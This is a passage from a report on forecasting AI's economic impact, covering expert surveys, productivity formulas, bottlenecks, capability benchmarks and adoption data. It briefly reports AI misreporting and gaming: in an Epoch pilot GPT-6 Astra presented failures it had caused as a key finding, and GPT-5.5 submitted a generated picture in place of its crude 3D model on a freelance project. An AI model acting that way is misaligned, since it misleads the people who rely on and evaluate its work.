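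Participation falls more noticeably. To estimate how much of the drop is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compare economists' forecasts for 2050 if AI progress is slow (59.2%) and if it is rapid (55.0%). Among some 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

In explaining why they forecast so little growth, economists most often cited how slowly electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. But the medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability distributions for participation in 2050 with rapid AI, about a seventh of the probability lay below 45%.

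### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. They pool all the forecasters' probability distributions and split the pool's variance (the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean) into four parts. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy within a given scenario makes up 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up 0.3%. Individual forecasters' uncertainty accounts for most of the rest.

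A simplified version with two scenarios, rapid AI and everything else, shows how such a split works:

$$V = \overline{\sigma^2} + \overline{p(1-p)}\,\Delta^2 + D + \mathrm{Var}(p)\,\Delta^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and $p$ is the probability the forecaster gives to rapid AI. A bar means an average over forecasters. $\Delta$ is the difference rapid AI makes to expected growth in the pool, and $D$ is the variance between forecasters' expectations within a scenario. The second-to-last term is disagreement about the economy, and the last is disagreement about AI.

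Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect 2% growth without rapid AI. Within each scenario, each forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so $\sigma^2$ is 1. Both give rapid AI a 20% chance, but Ana expects 3% growth if it comes and Ben expects 7%. Each is two points from their average of 5%, which gives a variance of 4. That variance applies only to the 20% of futures with rapid AI, so $D$ is 0.8. Rapid AI adds three points to growth on average, so their uncertainty about whether it comes contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 9, or 1.44. The three terms add up to 3.24, and disagreement about the economy is 25% of that.

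The middle column below gives Ana and Ben the same economics and different views of AI. In the last column they disagree about both.

| | Same AI, different economics | Different AI, same economics | Different on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI (Ana, Ben) | 20%, 20% | 5%, 35% | 10%, 90% |
| Growth with rapid AI (Ana, Ben) | 3%, 7% | 5%, 5% | 3%, 7% |
| Own uncertainty about the economy | 31% | 41% | 14% |
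| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 44% | 51% | 27% |
| Disagreement about the economy | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Disagreement about AI | 0% | 8% | 48% |

In the middle column, Ben thinks rapid AI is seven times as likely as Ana does, and they agree about everything else. Their disagreement accounts for only 8% of the variance because neither of them is sure, so a small share for AI doesn't mean that people nearly agree about it. The split also depends heavily on who is in the sample. In the last column, Ana and Ben hold the same opinions about the economy as in the first, but their disagreement about it has shrunk from 25% to 10% of the total.

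### What the 0.3% depends on

The published figures are enough for a rough reconstruction. The middle half of the economists gave rapid AI a probability between 7% and 20%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Rapid AI raises their growth forecast by about 0.9 points. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.9 and squaring the result gives a variance of about 0.008. The pooled forecast for 2025–29 has a variance of about 2.2, so disagreement about AI accounts for roughly 0.4% of it, close to the published figure. The share is so small because the economists gave rapid AI similar probabilities and expected it to have little effect on growth before 2030.

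If half the sample gave rapid AI a 90% chance and the other half 10%, with the same modest view of its effects, disagreement about AI would rise to about 6% of the variance, still well short of 16.1%. So Karger and colleagues' result would hold even with many more people who expect only fast AI, but probably not with people who expect both fast AI and very fast growth, as *AI 2027* does. The sample had few such people. Even among the AI experts, the middle half gave rapid AI only a 5% to 20% chance. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which reduces both kinds of disagreement, because some experts had forecast growth well above that.

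The difference in dates also makes rapid AI look unimportant, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast is an average over 2025–29. Someone who expects the decisive advances in 2029 would have little reason to raise that average, even if they expected 15% growth soon afterwards. Karger and colleagues draw the same conclusion for long-run outcomes. Looking at long-run outcomes avoids this problem, but the scenarios don't specify how AI develops between 2030 and 2050, so two people who agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about its next twenty years would count as disagreeing about the economy.

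A similar confusion can arise about AI in 2030. The decomposition uses two coarse groups of scenarios, so any disagreement within a group counts as disagreement about economics. "Rapid" covers both an AI slightly better than a good paralegal and one that makes a decade of discoveries in a month. If one economist pictures the paralegal and another the discoveries, their growth forecasts will differ because they expect different AI capabilities. There is some evidence of this in the written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, which is at least partly a belief about what AI can do.

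Because of these problems, the 16.1% probably overstates purely economic disagreement, and the 0.3% probably understates how much people in general disagree about AI. (A later expert panel has also moved towards rapid progress.) The spread within the rapid scenario holds up well. Karger and colleagues' respondents were given a fairly detailed description of very capable AI, and many still expected an ordinary economy.

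### Anthropic's staff and the public

That survey included few people who build AI for a living. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026 mostly the same questions as the 10,980 US adults whose answers Korinek and colleagues ran through their model. The two groups see today's AI similarly, according to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), but they disagree about the next few years.

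| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The middle two rows cover adults with a job, and the last row covers adults who use AI at work. Some of the gap comes from the jobs themselves, since a roofer and a programmer could hold identical beliefs about AI and give very different answers about their own work. The question about Nobel-level discoveries avoids this problem because it is the same for everybody, and the gap there is very large. That gap may close somewhat, since Park reports that 44% of adults expected such discoveries when the survey company asked a new sample in September.

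Among both employees and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues infer that the two groups do not seem to hold different theories of the labour market. If so, an employee who expects AI to do 75% of the work and a member of the public who expects 28% disagree about unemployment mainly because they disagree about AI.

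This supports Cunningham, but it is weaker evidence than a conditional forecast. Nobody in the survey had to say what unemployment would be if AI could do 75% of their work. The link comes from comparing different people, and gloomy people may expect both that AI will take their own job and that unemployment will rise, without thinking that one causes the other. Even if the average link is similar across groups, people in the same group who expect the same of AI may expect very different unemployment rates.

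Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The model uses the same economics for everyone, so results can differ only because of people's answers, though these include answers about adoption and how long it takes to find a new job. The gap is therefore not more proof that the dispute is about AI. In the appendix, beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap, as Park's summary notes. Those beliefs are partly about AI and partly about the economy, because how much time a tool saves depends on the tool, the job and how well the person uses it.

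The surveys are fairly easy to reconcile because they made different comparisons. Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between groups, while Sacher and colleagues compared one unusual group with everyone else. So AI insiders can differ from the public mainly over AI while economists differ from each other mainly over the economy.

### One formula with different inputs

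Economists can also disagree about AI without noticing, because assumptions about it enter their formulas as ordinary numbers. Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four of them:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{exposed} \times \text{automated} \times \text{labour cost saving} \times \text{labour's share of cost}$$

Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the labour cost savings on these tasks at 27%. Labour is only part of what a task costs, and his ten-year productivity gain of 0.71% implies that its share is about 57% (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071). Spread over ten years, the gain is about 0.07% a year.

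Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same type of formula as Acemoglu but read the research on each input differently. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, much smaller differences in each can produce a gap that large. For illustration (these are not Aghion and Bunel's inputs), suppose 60% of tasks are exposed, firms automate half of them, and the saving is 40%. With labour's share unchanged, the product is 6.8% over ten years.

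Exposure is a judgement about AI, and the cost saving is largely one too. The share that firms automate is closer to a judgement about the economy, although it also depends on how cheap AI becomes. In the illustration, exposure triples, the cost saving rises by half, and automation slightly more than doubles. Views about AI therefore account for most of the gap between the two estimates, even though it looks like a dispute among economists. Cunningham objects that both estimates, Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, take AI roughly as it was in 2024, so even the higher one leaves out whatever better models can do.

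Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from history instead of task counts. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matches the electrification of Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s. Here they disagree with Acemoglu about which past technology, if any, AI resembles.

The low forecasts are less independent than they look. Cunningham's notes show that IMF researchers reused Acemoglu's 23% and 27% for Europe, with 19.9% for exposure, and that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US forecasting group, reused the 23%. If the 23% is too low, several forecasts are too low. It comes from a 2024 study, and AI has become much more capable since.

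### Bottlenecks

Acemoglu's formula works for small changes. If AI becomes enormously productive, the tasks that it cannot do begin to matter more than the tasks that it can. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists, applied this bottleneck argument to AI in 2026. In a simple version, AI does half of all tasks with productivity $A$, people do the other half with labour $L$, and output is

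$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/A + 0.5/L}.$$

If each case at a law firm takes half an hour of drafting and half an hour with the client, the firm handles one case an hour when $A$ and $L$ are both 1. If AI drafts twice as fast, $Y$ is 1.33. If it drafts ten times as fast, $Y$ is 1.82. Even if drafting takes no time, each case still takes half an hour with the client, so output only doubles.

This is the best argument for expecting modest growth even with extremely capable AI. But a doubling still adds about 7% a year if spread over ten years, and about 2.3% if spread over thirty. The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario therefore require either slow adoption as well as this bottleneck, or a tighter bottleneck.

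The ceiling depends on the share of tasks left to people. If AI does a share $s$ of the tasks and $L$ stays at 1, output cannot exceed $1/(1-s)$ times its old level. The limit is twice the old level if AI does 50% of tasks, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Two economists who accept the formula may therefore sound as if they disagree about growth theory when they disagree about how many tasks AI will do. If one thinks AI will stop at half of all tasks and the other expects it to reach nearly all of them, they will make very different forecasts.

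Other parts of the argument are about the economy. The formula assumes that people's tasks and AI's tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If customers would buy more documents instead of the meeting, there would be no fixed ceiling. $L$ can also change. If everyone AI displaces from drafting moves to client meetings, $L$ doubles to 2 and output quadruples. If none of them can move, output only doubles and half the staff is out of work. So how fast workers change jobs affects growth as well as unemployment.

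Bottlenecks also benefit the people who work in them, because their labour becomes the scarce input. In Epoch AI's GATE model, wages first rise dramatically and collapse only at some point after full automation. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages eventually fall by about 85%. A forecaster who expects lasting bottlenecks therefore has some reason to think people can adapt fast enough even if AI is very capable, provided workers can move into the jobs that remain.

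Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding several obstacles to GATE, a model of the whole economy, slowed growth less than the model's builders had expected. The obstacles included labour frictions, uncertain investors and too little spending on research. The builders still advise only moderate confidence in explosive growth, and Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not personally expect 30% growth over the next ten years. The result is a reason to doubt that naming a few obstacles is enough to rule out fast growth, but it can't show how quickly a real hospital would reorganise.

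### Who disagrees about what

Anthropic's staff and the American public disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much time it will save. Tests of AI on real work provide direct evidence on this, though strong starting beliefs may keep the two groups' views apart for a while. The public should move towards the staff's view if such tests show AI doing most office work in 2028, and the staff should move towards the public's view if AI stalls.

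Economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, although some of that disagreement is really about AI itself. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, but if progress is rapid, economists expected 3.5% growth in the 2040s and AI experts expected 5.3%. Another benchmark result would do little to settle this difference. Data on AI adoption, on which tasks people still do, and on whether displaced workers move into those tasks would help more.

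Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about both how fast AI will improve and how fast people can adapt. They would not count a breakthrough in AI as evidence against their view, so a forecaster who wants to persuade them has to show that firms are reorganising quickly.

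## Measuring how fast AI's economic capabilities improve

Nobody has yet tested AI on tasks drawn at random from all paid work, so forecasters rely on narrower measures. Some resemble school exams, and others use projects that clients paid for. Measures closer to paid work usually cost more to run, because a person has to assess work such as a floor plan, while a program can mark a maths problem.

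### Exam-style benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare models. In an exam-style benchmark, the problems have clear answers, a program marks them, and the score is the share the model gets right. Models have almost reached the maximum score on two of the hardest. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Scores can also rise quickly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty in six months.

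A test no longer shows which model is better when every new model scores 98%, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, with Astra ahead on mathematics and Fable on software. The points rank the models, but nobody knows how much more work, such as hours of bookkeeping, a two-point lead represents.

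*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, and seldom to compare AI with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch AI recently reviewed eight, of which it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

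### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
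3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the task's length.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is $h$, the length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Take an agent with an eight-hour horizon and, for illustration, set $b$ to 1. It succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes.

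The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown so much that METR can no longer measure it well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few tasks the model could not do. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its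 hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check.

In a January revision, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or grown 3.6 times a year. Progress has been faster since 2023, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in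 either direction.

The same proportional increase in AI's time horizon can reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

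A long horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model would do most jobs. The tasks are tidy, and the people METR times are new to them, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. A programmer who already knew the code would be faster. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new evaluation of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The staff do rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it.

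### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People write the tasks and grade the results against an expert's work. A win rate of 50% means graders prefer the AI's version as often as the expert's, and AI has passed that mark in some occupations.

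The Remote Labor Index at first showed much weaker AI performance. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the conflict between the results to each team putting together its own tasks.

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as redesigning an engagement ring and animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and $600 each on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

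| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

(The Decoder gives 16.1% for July.) The rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but better models may not account for all of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes changes to the set-up before the July round. Agents could operate professional design software on a full desktop, and a second AI criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, both well below the average fee. Anthropic published the November figure for its own model, and its table gives about 21% for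 both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The latest record therefore depends on a single model, though even 21% is eight times the rate a year earlier.

Human judges make the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety has tried to replace them with an AI judge, tuned until its verdicts matched people's on older models. On newer models the AI judge was far too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open and inspect the design file to notice this, and AI is still weak at that kind of work. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

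The 41.3% figure does not settle whether AI can do 40% of paid work, because the index covers only remote freelance projects. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of US workers. If AI could do 41.3% of the work in those occupations and nothing else, it could do about 26% of all US work, measured by headcount. Even that estimate is generous, because freelance projects are easier to hand over than most office work.

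### Tests on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI tests models on the work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a *rubric*, a list of what Epoch would expect of an employee's work, and only a score of 100% means the AI could take over the task. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

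In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

OpenAI has seen a similar gap internally. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI published less flattering figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for *inference*,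 the running of finished models.

### AI company revenue

Revenue is the measure closest to paid work, because it consists of payments. It covers everyone who buys AI, and customers judge the product by deciding whether to keep paying. Nobody can train a model to do well on this measure without making something people want.

But revenue depends on price and adoption as well as capability. Suppose an AI company charges $10 to draft a contract. If competition halves the price and customers order 50% more contracts, revenue falls by a quarter even though AI does 50% more work. Revenue can also double without any improvement in the model if twice as many firms sign up. And it may come from a narrow part of the economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to be concentrated in sectors that can use the best models most profitably. Revenue could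 then rise sharply with little effect on most occupations.

AI companies' spending has a related problem as a measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion and about ninety times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Part of the money goes to serving paying customers and part to training future models, so the total reflects what the company hopes to sell as well as what it sells now.

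### How AI can match 41% of freelancers and no member of staff

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects but failed all 11 of Epoch's tasks. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference, because a model with a 41% chance of passing each task would fail all 11 only about 0.3% of the time.

Much of the difference comes from which tasks the organisers chose. Clients can give freelance projects to strangers, so the projects come with a clear brief and all the necessary files. Epoch's tasks include work that few people would give to a stranger, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Concentrating on what AI still gets wrong makes sense, but if Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that AI masters, the pass rate will stay near zero however good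 AI becomes. The test also has only 11 tasks, so a model that could do 20% of Epoch's work would still fail all of them about one time in twelve. The best model scores 12% on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, partly because they also chose tasks at the limit of AI's abilities.

Context matters too. A designer at Epoch has absorbed the house style over months, but Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graph after receiving many examples of that style.

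The pass marks also differ. A freelance project passes if the judges like the AI's version at least as much as one professional's, flaws included. At Epoch, a result fails if it meets only nine of ten requirements. Even by the easier freelance standard, an employer has to check every project, because nobody knows in advance which 41% will pass.

Finally, the same model can be excellent at one task and poor at the next. In ordinary software work, longer tasks are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern among freelance projects. AI took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks this unevenness has become harder to describe because the gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Most jobs contain both kinds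 of task, so employers still need people for the parts AI does badly.

### Why progress can look slow and then sudden

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. A 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time if $p$ is 95%, and 82% of the time if $p$ is 99%. In the table below, each row has half the error rate of the row above.

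| Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 78% |

If the error rate halves every six months, someone who looks only at finished jobs sees almost no change for the first half-year. Over the next year and a half, the success rate climbs from 1% to 60%, though the AI has been improving at the same pace throughout.

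If every project in the Remote Labor Index had 20 such steps, the sixteenfold rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would require accuracy per step to rise from about 83% to 96%, which is a large but less startling improvement.

On real work, agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent that notices and fixes half its mistakes raises its accuracy from 95% to 97.5% per step, which is presumably why adding an AI critic helped on freelance projects. Somerstep and colleagues tested an agent on simulated office tasks in which it got only about 60% of the required software commands right. Under the formula, hardly any long task should have gone well. Yet its workflows scored an average of 4.08 out of 5 (with another AI as the judge), so many of the mistakes must have done limited harm. But mistakes are also not independent. GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, and an AI that cannot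 do one particular step will fail however reliable it is at the other 19.

### Whether the measures mislead

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that people who extrapolate from AI's present abilities will badly underestimate its future ones. He cites a series of past extrapolations that failed. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Learning systems soon made that view obsolete. A 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Much like Cunningham, Erdil objects that Acemoglu's low estimate leaves out tasks that AI cannot do yet.

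For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, Erdil proposes estimating the chance of success from the evolution of the human brain. He estimates that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's takes at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations, because evolution used no more than that. AI developers had used up to 10³⁰ and might use a thousand times more by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to be at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, they would cover 3 of the 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers have options that evolution lacked. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, since lowering it to 10³⁵ would raise the 20% to 60%.

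His warning about extrapolation has held up better than that calculation could. In March 2025 he predicted that if a good benchmark for remote work existed, AI would do very badly on it, and that a straight line through the scores might put success decades away. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later. A straight line through its first two results, 2.5% and 4.17%, reaches 100% in about 2050, but eight months after the second result the score was already 41.3%.

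Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite complaint, that benchmarks make AI look far more useful than it is. He compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons for the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give their AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

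The choice of 80% matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably more than ten times their 80% one. Some tasks may also be impossible, and if a fifth of the requests of a given length are, no AI can exceed 80% at that length. Naam answers this objection, and also the objections that his conversion from benchmark scores is unreliable and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Still, research at an AI company is unusually hard work, and the ratio for an insurance office could be quite different.

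Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings. If he is right about the gap, and horizons on real work double as fast as METR's, real work trails the benchmarks by 20 months at the recent pace, or 2.7 years at the slower pace since 2019. A delay of that size would give firms and workers some extra time, but it would not support a forecast that AI needs decades to become capable. Naam's other claim is more important for the fast-adjustment view. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen every year. So far, though, his finding rests on four months of data from one company, and progress on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses real commissions and human judges, has sped up.

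Erdil considers extrapolation fairly reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Remote freelance work has now reached that level, so its recent trend deserves more weight than it did a year ago. AI still does very little of most physical work, so a low score there today is a much weaker guide to performance in 2030.

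## Measuring how fast firms and workers adapt

An AI model that matches freelancers on 41% of projects affects employment only once firms use it. The main US count of firms using AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied, tabulates the results. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Large firms use it most, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees.

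### How the question changes the answer

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%. The change in wording caused the jump, because the old question left out marketing and bookkeeping, where firms commonly start using AI. The equivalent European survey lists eight AI technologies and counts their use for any business purpose. By that standard, five times as many European firms use AI as use it in production. If the same ratio held in the US, about 34% of American firms would already have been using AI in early 2025.

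The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. So far the new name seems to have had little effect on the results, since the first two were 24.2% and 25.0%.

A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. But when the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives in November 2025, the employment-weighted figure was 78% (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Weighting explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Most of the rest probably comes from differences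 in who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use, while firms answering the Census survey may think that only substantial use counts.

Surveys of workers disagree too. In October 2025 a Federal Reserve survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). A month later the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, found 41%. In February 2026 Gallup got 50% by including people who use AI at work only now and then (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). Someone comparing the October and February figures could conclude that adoption had doubled in four months. A forecasting question about adoption should therefore quote the survey's exact wording.

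### Hours of work

Even a perfect count of AI users would not measure how much they use it. A law firm counts as an adopter whether one partner polishes emails with a chatbot or AI reviews every contract. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) instead estimates the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that this share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Since 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, users averaged about six hours with it in a 40-hour week.

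The economists who gave forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI expected the share of work hours to reach 10.1% in 2030. The share is still small, at 6.3%, but if it keeps growing by about 1.5 percentage points a year, it will reach 10.1% around the end of 2028 and roughly 13% by the end of 2030. Adoption is therefore somewhat ahead of their forecast.

Adoption could also speed up even if AI stopped improving. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that at least one in five workers uses generative AI in 80% of occupations, but in most of these occupations fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than colleagues who do similar work. If the others caught up, the share of work hours spent using AI would rise.

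The measure counts only hours in which a person works with AI, a flaw that will matter more as AI improves. If an insurer lets an AI agent settle claims overnight and employs fewer clerks, the agent's work isn't counted, and the clerks who left no longer add assisted hours. The share could level off or fall even as AI takes over more work.

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their employment so far. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, cited in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% of firms reported that AI had increased their employment over the past six months, 2.0% reported that it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about the past three years, and nine in ten saw no impact from AI on employment or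 productivity. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Surveys like these may miss slow changes. If AI leads a firm to hire three graduates instead of five, its manager may not think of that as AI reducing employment, because the firm has still added three people.

### From faster coding to finished software

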